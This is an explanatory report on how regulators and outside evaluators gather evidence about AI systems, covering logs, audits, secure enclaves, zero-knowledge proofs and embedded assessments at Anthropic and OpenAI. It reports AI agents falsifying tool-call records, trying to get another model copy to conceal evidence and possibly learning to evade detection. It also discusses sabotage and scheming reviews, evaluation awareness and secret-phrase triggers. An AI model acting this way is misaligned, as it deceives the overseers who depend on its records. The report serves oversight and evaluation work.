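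Catching obvious misconduct offers limited reassurance, because it is weak evidence that a company can catch subtle misconduct. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer problems, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could then read either an increase or a decrease in recorded violations as bad news. METR thinks a conventional evaluation before release can't show whether a model has learned to avoid detection, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

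### Tampering and gaps

The agents at OpenAI falsified some of their own records. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, that a tool call was not what it appeared to be. In one, the agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious trials. It can't rule out more ambitious ones, which would have been harder to notice.

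A tamper-evident log would not have prevented this, because it would preserve a false entry. The bank can protect itself better by having a separate system write the log somewhere the agent can't reach, and by comparing the log with records that other people keep. If the agent's log lists a payment of £80 to the electricity company and the receiving bank's records show that a stranger got £800, the regulator knows something is wrong without having to understand how it was done.

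Records also disappear by accident. Most of the transcripts that METR received were missing a little activity, partly because resets had wiped some agents' recent history. A few days before the attack, OpenAI had replaced the server that agents were using to communicate, after the agents caused an outage. The repair was sensible, but it erased all the messages on an earlier board, which investigators later wanted as evidence. Companies should therefore copy a faulty system before fixing it.

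To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

The bank's regulator could do the same with payments. If it picks 300 at random from the payment system and finds every one in the agent's log, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of payments are missing from the log. But those missing payments could include nearly all of the violations, for example if a fault makes the agent both skip confirmation and crash before writing to its log.

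### Too much to read, and too private to share

Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged 3 million, someone reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 100 years of full-time work to read all 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These agents were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act so charitably that its summary was misleading.

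The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR saw no sign that they had lied to protect other agents, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. A regulator could use another company's model instead, and could also plant transcripts with known violations among the real ones to measure how many the analysts report.

Volume is less of a problem when the question is narrow. If the bank linked each payment to its confirmation, software can list the payments that have no link, and staff can read the reasoning in those few cases instead of a year of transcripts. Looking for a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of takes much more reading.

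Detailed records also intrude on people's privacy. The bank's transcripts will contain balances and addresses, and sometimes a customer's explanation that she missed a payment because she was in hospital. The agent may repeat all of it in its chain of thought, where software that masks account fields won't find it. Keeping everything indefinitely would create a dangerous archive, but if the bank deletes records quickly, the evidence could be gone before a customer notices that money is missing.

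Masking has to preserve the information the regulator needs. If the bank replaces every payee's name with "[NAME]", the regulator cannot tell whether the agent paid the person the customer approved. If the bank instead gives each payee a consistent code and keeps the key separately, the regulator can compare the codes for the approved and actual payees without learning who they are.

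## Evidence about how a system was built and is run

The bank's records can show that its agent sent £2 million without a confirmation, but they may not show whether anyone had tested that version of the agent or who decided to let it move so much money. The regulator needs to get that information from the people who built and run the agent, and from their documents.

| What the regulator examines | Question it can answer | Why querying the agent can't answer it |
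|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the supplier use customers' records without permission? | The agent may never repeat what it learned from them |
| Training methods and rewards | Did training reward the agent for completing payments, confirmed or not? | Good behaviour in a test doesn't reveal what earned the rewards |
| Source code | Does every route to the payment system include the confirmation check? | A tester may never hit on the route that avoids it |
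| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Did the bank tell the agent to recommend the bank's own loans first? | The agent may refuse to reveal its instructions, or invent some |
| Tool permissions | Could the agent raise a customer's daily limit? | It may have this power and never use it |
| Change log | Did the bank test the version that was running on 3 March? | Today's agent may be a different version |
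| Internal test results | How many times did the bank run the test before it got a clean result? | The agent has no record of earlier runs |
| Staff interviews | Can the safety team stop a release, or only object to it? | The answer depends on people at the bank |

Training data can also change what a test score means, because a model that has already seen the questions may just remember the answers. Examining the data can reveal problems nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues cite two audits of widely used datasets that found hateful material and child abuse content that others had overlooked.

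METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of evidence about rewards that nobody could have obtained by talking to the model. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, partly because its training didn't directly reward seeking power. Anthropic had checked this by scanning the simulated tasks it used in training. METR originally had a significant objection to how Anthropic's report described this evidence. Anthropic then told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human review had found those tasks no more worrying than the rest. It also shared results from further scans, and METR downgraded its objection to a minor one.

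### Choosing what to test

Suppose the source code shows that payments scheduled in advance reach the payment system by a separate route. Scheduled payments make up 1 in 2,000 requests, and the agent skips the confirmation for 10% of them, so it violates the rule in 1 of every 20,000 requests. A tester who picks requests at random needs about 60,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a violation, while one who has read the code can test only scheduled payments and needs 29 for the same chance. To estimate the overall violation rate, the tester must also know how common scheduled payments are, which the bank can look up.

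Access to code also makes some tests stronger. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning depends on settings that developers often spend weeks or months choosing. An outside examiner who has to guess these settings may fail to bring out an ability and wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

Examiners can use internal test results to see what the company has already tried, and then try something else. But if they rely too much on the company's documents, they may miss whatever the company missed. Some random tests are therefore worth keeping, even when the documents suggest better ones.

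### A survey of 16 employees

METR's reviews of Anthropic's work show how access to the original evidence can expose a misleading summary. Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none thought it could.

Three respondents had at first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR wrote in its sabotage review that all five had changed their answers. While preparing its later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15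 negative answers and one missing.

The 15 negative answers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. METR obtained the survey questions and found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey results would still have shown that none of them believed it. Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. If it had questioned the other 11 again, some might have revised their answers toward more risk. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

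METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. A regulator who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that the agreement depended on this other evidence. This matters most before a release, when there is no public use to rely on.

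For the sabotage review, METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It thought the redactions were reasonable and said the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. Some of the answers resolved objections. Another answer revealed faults in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported, which made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to suspect faults in the other experiments.

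METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It mainly objected that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's tests, and that there was little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Anthropic could veto the publication of either review. Such a veto can bias the public record, because only reviews the company tolerates will appear. The risk was smaller here because METR could say publicly that it was carrying out each review, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review altogether.

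### A review without the internal documents

External scrutiny of this kind is still rare. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that none of the work it cites on alignment safety cases had gone through formal peer review.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had much less information than METR did. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people spent about four person-months on the review, working mainly from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

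The reviewers couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They didn't know which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the system. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. They also found no published hazard analysis and couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

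DeepMind may well have had documents that answered these questions. METR could ask about gaps it found in Anthropic's report, and the answers sometimes removed its objections, but the reviewers of DeepMind's public argument could only report the gaps they found. Their review is good evidence that the public argument was incomplete, but weak evidence about what DeepMind had done internally.

The reviewers also found a problem that more documents might not have solved. DeepMind's argument depended on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, but developers want to improve these abilities because they make products more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the safety case to state what observation would invalidate it.

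### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) showing how much to rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit should detect | What the auditor still has to assume | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with filters on or off; output probabilities and chain of thought; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | The company's statements are mostly true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
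| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, samples of logs and data, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | The sampled areas represent the rest, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine any process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
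| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. It estimated that the top two levels might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

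The levels express confidence in words. An AAL-3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true", and AAL-4 is meant to be good enough to verify a treaty. These descriptions aren't based on error rates, so a regulator can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them. Auditors could start to measure that ratio by asking a company to plant some false records and counting how many an AAL-2 audit finds.

The scale is also designed for judging whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an auditor who examines only the best-known product may miss a riskier one. For example, the bank's customer service agent might be well controlled while an internal version has much wider permissions. A claim about the whole company therefore needs a broad audit. But to verify that the payment system rejects unconfirmed transfers, a regulator needs all of the code for that one check and almost nothing about how the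 model was trained. A company could receive a high assurance level without anyone having read that code.

Real reviews don't fit the scale neatly either. In its sabotage review, METR had an unredacted risk report, which is typical of AAL-2. But it completed the initial review in about three weeks and relied heavily on Anthropic's own account of its evidence, as an AAL-1 auditor would.

### When three companies each know part of the answer

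A regulator with complete access to the bank could still lack the facts it needs. Reed and colleagues divide the supply chain into the developer, which trains the model; the deployer, which adapts it for a purpose; and the user, here the bank. (The EU's AI Act calls the bank's role "deployer", so a regulator should check which meaning a document uses.) Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know what they want the system to do but may not know about those weaknesses.

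Suppose a software company builds the bank's agent on another developer's model, and the company's code permits a transfer if the word "confirmed" appears in the conversation. The developer then updates the model, and the new version often writes "Once you have confirmed, I'll make the payment." The agent's own words now satisfy the check. The developer's records show a harmless change of style, the software company's code meets its specification, and the bank hasn't changed any settings. A regulator with full access to only one of these companies could easily find nothing wrong.

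Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the bank may not know about such a risk. A supplier may keep information secret for commercial reasons, it may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when the parts work together. Better disclosure would reduce secrecy, but it wouldn't reveal a problem that no supplier knows about. Finding such a problem requires a new test of the assembled agent, so the companies have to tell one another when they change their parts.

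The missing information may determine which rules apply. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* points out that under the AI Act this depends partly on the system's intended use, which the model's developer may not know. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but give the other companies responsibility according to their knowledge, control and contribution to the risk. An assessor can prepare for missing information by listing the facts that a compliance claim depends on and which company holds each one.

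### Checking documents that the company wrote

Documents about an AI system usually come from the company under review, which has an interest in the result. Some may be false, and a true document may leave out the most important fact, as Volkswagen's early disclosures did.

Records that staff make while working are generally better evidence than a report written for the regulator, provided that the regulator chooses which records to see. If the bank claims that staff read all 2,000 serious flags last year, the regulator can pick 60 at random and ask for the original notes. If staff had ignored 5% of the flags, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one ignored flag. If the bank picked the 60, finding notes for all of them would show very little.

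*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several other checks. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the tested model's statistical signature matches the deployed model's. At higher levels, auditors would compare public documents with private ones and check whether the company's use of computing power matches the training runs it disclosed. Whistleblowing channels and rewards could reveal facts that are not in any document.

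Interviews with employees can also provide evidence about how a system was built and is run, but it matters who chooses the employees. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safety work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select which staff one of the four, Apollo Research, can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that other employees may approach the assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it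 expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The interviews can still be useful despite these limits, because an approved employee can explain a confusing result or admit that a test failed. But if no interviewee mentions a problem, that is weak evidence that there isn't one, because an employee who knows of a problem may not be on the list, or may not want to raise it with OpenAI involved.

If a company refuses to hand something over without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference. Suppose 60% of banks that had broken a rule would withhold a change log, compared with 10% of compliant banks. A regulator who started at even odds should be 86% confident that a refusing bank broke the rule. If half of the compliant banks would also refuse, because the log contains security details, the figure is only 55%. The regulator should therefore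 offer a safe way to inspect the log before treating a refusal as suspicious.

Documents from suppliers are harder to check because the bank may be unable to verify them itself. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* calls verifying such information without direct access an open problem, though researchers are working on cryptographic methods.

The public, in turn, has to trust the assessor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Evaluators can also state whether redacted information matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted,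 the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Procedure without safety

A company can have excellent paperwork and still have a dangerous product. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a checkbox exercise. For example, a manager at the bank might approve every new version of the agent without reading the test report, and the file would still look complete.

For some claims, the regulator needs to check the procedure itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that required the company's leaders to tell its board about a decision to deploy a model before going ahead. Dated minutes could establish whether they did so, regardless of how the model behaves.

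Even then, the regulator has to check that people actually carry out a procedure and don't just complete the paperwork. If the manager at the bank received a 200-page test report at 3:00 and approved the release at 3:01, the signature satisfies a rule that requires a signature but not one that requires a review of the results. A power to commission a review is also of little use if nobody exercises it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

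Documents provide only indirect support for claims about what a system does or can do. For instance, a description of a safeguard doesn't show how well it works. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A safeguard's coverage matters too. In its sabotage review, METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Anthropic's coding agent from 10% to nearly 100%.

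Good procedures can still justify some confidence before testing begins. If the bank's records show that it retests the agent after every update and has twice delayed a release because of the results, the regulator has reason to think the agent is more likely to comply. But nobody has measured how much more often the agents of well-run companies obey the rules, so any number would be a guess.

Records can be more informative when they reveal a problem than when they show none. If the change log shows that the bank last tested the agent in April and replaced the model in May, the regulator knows at once that the April results don't cover the agent now in use.

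## Ways to give access without releasing the model

A developer has good reason not to send its model's weights to everyone who needs to examine them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its filters or train away its refusals, and the developer can't take the copy back.

Other kinds of deep access are risky too. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to carry out a cyberattack. A list of weaknesses in an output classifier would help attackers if it leaked, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry trade secrets from one to another. Even an honest evaluator can create risks. Tlaie and Farrell's list of threats to remote evaluations includes state spies who break into the evaluator's systems and an evaluator who carelessly stores a password where others can find it.

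Output probabilities can also reveal how a developer built its model. To score each possible next token, a language model multiplies its final activations $h$ by a matrix $U$:

$$\text{scores} = U h$$

If $h$ contains 8,000 numbers, every list of scores is a combination of the same 8,000 columns of $U$, however large the vocabulary is. An examiner who collects the scores for slightly more than 8,000 prompts can therefore work out how many numbers $h$ contains, which the developer may want to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2024), who recovered details of this kind from output probabilities.

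| Arrangement | What the examiner can do | What it protects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Read and change activations on the developer's servers | The weights | The developer runs the software and sees every request |
| Supervised room | Use models, code and documents on the developer's machines | Anything the developer doesn't let out of the room | Small teams and short visits |
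| Secure enclave | Run an agreed program on sealed weights and sealed tests | The weights from the examiner, and the tests from the developer | Not yet practical for the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Check a proof of one precise statement about the model | The weights and almost everything else | A huge amount of computation |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company for weeks or months | Whatever the contract excludes | The company's cooperation can end |

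### Research interfaces and supervised rooms

An examiner uses a research interface to send instructions such as "run this prompt, replace the activations at layer 40, and return the answer". The developer's server carries them out and returns the result. This gives the examiner de facto white-box access, which can support probes, patching, gradient searches and fine-tuning. Tlaie and Farrell name the National Deep Inference Fabric and nnsight among the projects building tools for such work.

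The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the server. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second. Stealing all 2 terabytes would take about 230 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

The same limit slows down honest examiners. If the model has 10,000 activations per token at each layer, 1,000 responses of 500 tokens produce 10 gigabytes of activations per layer. Downloading the activations takes 28 hours for one layer and nearly four months for 100 layers. The examiner should therefore train the probe on the developer's server and download only the probe, which takes less than a second.

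An examiner who uses an interface has to trust that it returns real activations. One check is to load an open model into the interface and compare the activations with those from the examiner's own copy of that model. This would catch an ordinary bug, but a dishonest developer could make the interface return correct activations for the open model and false ones for the developer's model.

Documents and source code are harder to put behind an interface, so the examiner may have to visit the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries handle such visits. The company screens the visitors and gives them accounts that expire automatically and allow access only to what the visitors need. The visitors read documents in a dedicated room, and the system logs every file they open.

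Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation because the developer keeps full control over the weights and data. They don't expect mandatory inspections across borders soon, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. They recommend voluntary visits in the meantime.

Short visits limit what examiners can investigate. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack at first had only two days at OpenAI, and got six in total because OpenAI invited them back twice.

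With both arrangements, the developer can see which tests the examiner runs and could train its next model to pass them. An enclave can prevent this.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps code and data sealed even from the people who run the computer. An examination could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the examiner encrypts the test questions.
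2. The chip loads a program that both sides have agreed on and signs a statement containing the program's hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
3. Both sides check the hash and send the chip their decryption keys.
4. The program runs the tests and releases only the agreed results, such as a score.

The developer has to read the program before it runs, because a malicious program could release the weights as its "results". The developer can do this without seeing the questions.

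In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect the weights and data, but wrote that nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of weights. Seth and Sankarapu are more optimistic about models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but think the extra computing needed is still prohibitive above 405 billion. These figures are estimates.

Memory is probably part of the problem. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes and fits on one H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes. A 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two chips, and a 405-billion-parameter model needs at least 11. With more than one chip, the enclave also has to protect the data that moves between them.

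Patching experiments also take more computation as models grow, even without an enclave. For example, an examiner might disable a model's components one at a time, on 100 prompts of 200 tokens each, using a chip that does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second.

| Parameters | Components | Tokens to process | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 5,120 | 102 million | about 10 hours |
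| 405 billion | 16,128 | 323 million | about 7.6 days |

Only the smaller experiment fits within the compute budget of one H100-day that Seth and Sankarapu suggest. A leading developer could easily provide more compute, so the enclave is the harder problem.

Enclaves aren't perfectly secure either, because a very skilled attacker may be able to infer secrets from a chip's timing or power consumption. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would remove the need to trust the chip, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models.

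Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 an examiner will be able to complete an enclave audit in 72 hours. The audit would produce a certificate listing the probe's AUROC, the effect of disabling components, and the enclave's hash.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that a statement about the model is true without revealing the weights. The regulator doesn't run anything on the model.

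Suppose a company wants to prove that it knows a secret number $x$ without revealing it. The number is 7, and the company has published the remainder when $2^7$ is divided by 23, which is 13. (With real numbers, which are hundreds of digits long, nobody could work back from the remainder to $x$.) The company picks a random number $r = 3$, keeps it secret and sends $2^3 = 8$. The regulator replies with a random challenge, $c = 4$. The company then calculates $r + cx = 31$ and sends $s = 9$, the remainder after division by 11, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. The regulator checks that

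$$2^s \equiv 8 \times 13^c \pmod{23}$$

Both sides equal 6. A company that didn't know $x$ could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. The answer doesn't reveal $x$, because the regulator doesn't know $r$.

To prove what outputs a language model gives, the developer first publishes a hash $c = H(W, k)$ of the model's weights $W$ and a random key $k$. It then proves that it knows a $W$ and a $k$ that produce this hash, and that the model with weights $W$ gives the outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The proof has to cover every multiplication the model does, which for a 70-billion-parameter model is roughly 70 billion per token. Tlaie and Farrell note that researchers have proposed such proofs for machine learning, but say it remains to be seen how well they scale to leading language models.

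A valid proof can still mislead if the developer chooses the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without a violation. The developer would therefore need about 20 attempts, on average, to find random numbers that produced no violations, and could then truthfully prove that result. To prevent this, the regulator should supply the random numbers after the developer has published the hash.

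The statement also has to be mathematically precise. "The model gave these 300 answers" is precise enough, but nobody knows how to write "the model has no hidden objective" as a formula.

### Is the inspected model the deployed one?

A developer could pass an inspection with one model and deploy another. This can happen without deception, because developers often keep training a model while outsiders evaluate it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. Evaluators can build tests on an early checkpoint and rerun them on the final version, but they should report which version produced each result.

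Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking the model's hash before an evaluation, so that nobody can substitute a safer version. The machines that serve customers need the same check. If those machines have secure enclaves, they can sign the hash of the model they have loaded, and the regulator can compare it with the hash from the evaluation.

Without such machines, inspectors can send the same prompts to both models and compare the answers. This takes many queries. If the inspected model answers "yes" to a prompt 70% of the time and the deployed one 60% of the time, the inspectors need about 350 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need far fewer if they can see the output probabilities. Neither method would detect a deployed model that answers differently only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

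An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and filters as well as its weights, so checking that the weights match isn't enough. The bank could publish a separate hash for each part, so that the regulator can see which part an update has changed.

| What the bank updates | What the regulator can keep | What the examiner should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Evidence about what the model is able to do | Behavioural tests, and checks that existing probes still work |
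| A tool or permission | The inspection of code that hasn't changed | Tests that use the tool, and a review of the new code |
| A filter's threshold | Tests of the model without its filters | Tests with planted violations |
| The model's weights | Evidence about the payment check and about procedures | Behavioural tests, probes and patching |

If the weights change at all, their hash no longer matches the tested model's, but the mismatch doesn't show how much the model has changed. For example, if the supplier compresses the weights to run the model faster, the hash changes even though the model may behave almost identically. The old test results can give the regulator some initial confidence in the new version, but they aren't tests of it.

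If the supplier updates the model every week and a full inspection takes 20 working days, the inspection report describes a model that is four versions old. The bank can rerun automated tests after every update, but the regulator still has to decide in advance which changes require a new inspection.

### Three levels of access

An evaluator may learn little from two days with full access to the weights, or from two months with only a chat window. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine model access, information and time into three access levels, which they believe match the standards of access in the EU's code of practice. These levels are different from the AALs in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describe how far a reader can rely on a whole audit.

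| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to the model, its checkpoints and a version without refusals; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; output probabilities; sampling settings; filter scores | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom training goal; full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt; topics in the training data; brief statements about internal tests; how the filters work and perform | Tool configurations; detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
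| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. A company that promises "grey-box access" should therefore say whether this includes fine-tuning.

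Actual evaluations have often been much shorter than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, for example, had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose an evaluator needs eight days to build a new test, four to run it, three to fix its faults and four to run it again. That fits into 20 business days, but an evaluator with a week has to use tests that already exist. Charnock and colleagues think such short evaluations often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

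More access of one kind can partly make up for less of another. For example, output probabilities can give a precise result from fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But an evaluator who has seen all the training data may still miss a backdoor that is easier to find with access to the activations.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought leading companies could clearly achieve AL2. They had found no company that gave outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluation of a closed model that used white-box access. By the end of the year, some evaluators had been promised much more time.

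### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

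In February and March, METR had already run a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the six-member team has access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff can share almost anything with them except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to redact information in categories fixed in advance, but it can no longer block publication, as it could with METR's earlier reviews.

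OpenAI followed on 16 November, describing its agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, they cover Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that studies the models' internals.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
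| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training through rewards) | The first phase covers only this run |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, roughly four times the 20 business days in AL1 of Charnock and colleagues' scale. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will see relevant code, training data, reasoning traces and the rewards that models received, and can query checkpoints. On the same scale, this is AL3 for time and for some of the information, but querying checkpoints is only AL1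 for model access. A report should give separate levels for time, information and model access, because a single level would hide this difference.

The agreements still fall short of Altman's pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models and selected tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but sees them as an apparent retreat from what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. In response, OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

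Anthropic has kept its pledge more fully so far, though METR's published assessments will be better evidence of this than the announcement. OpenAI has made a useful start on a weaker version.

### Independence inside the company

Evaluators inside a company can investigate questions that nobody could answer through an interface or an enclave, such as why staff ignored a warning. But they depend on the company for access and often for equipment.

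Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

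The point about authority is the most convincing. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors when it dislikes their findings. The ties are also a concern, but they haven't made METR's reviews worthless, since METR has publicly called some of Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

Payment can tie evaluators more closely to the companies they evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, so Accenture could lose more than the evaluation contract if it writes a harsh report. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such arrangements. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing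 power, devices and workspace, and has to approve the staff.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will hear less from staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

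Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a bypass that attackers could copy, provided the delay has a fixed limit.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never released. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model during its pilot, it couldn't publish the result, even though the model might already be able to harm outsiders.

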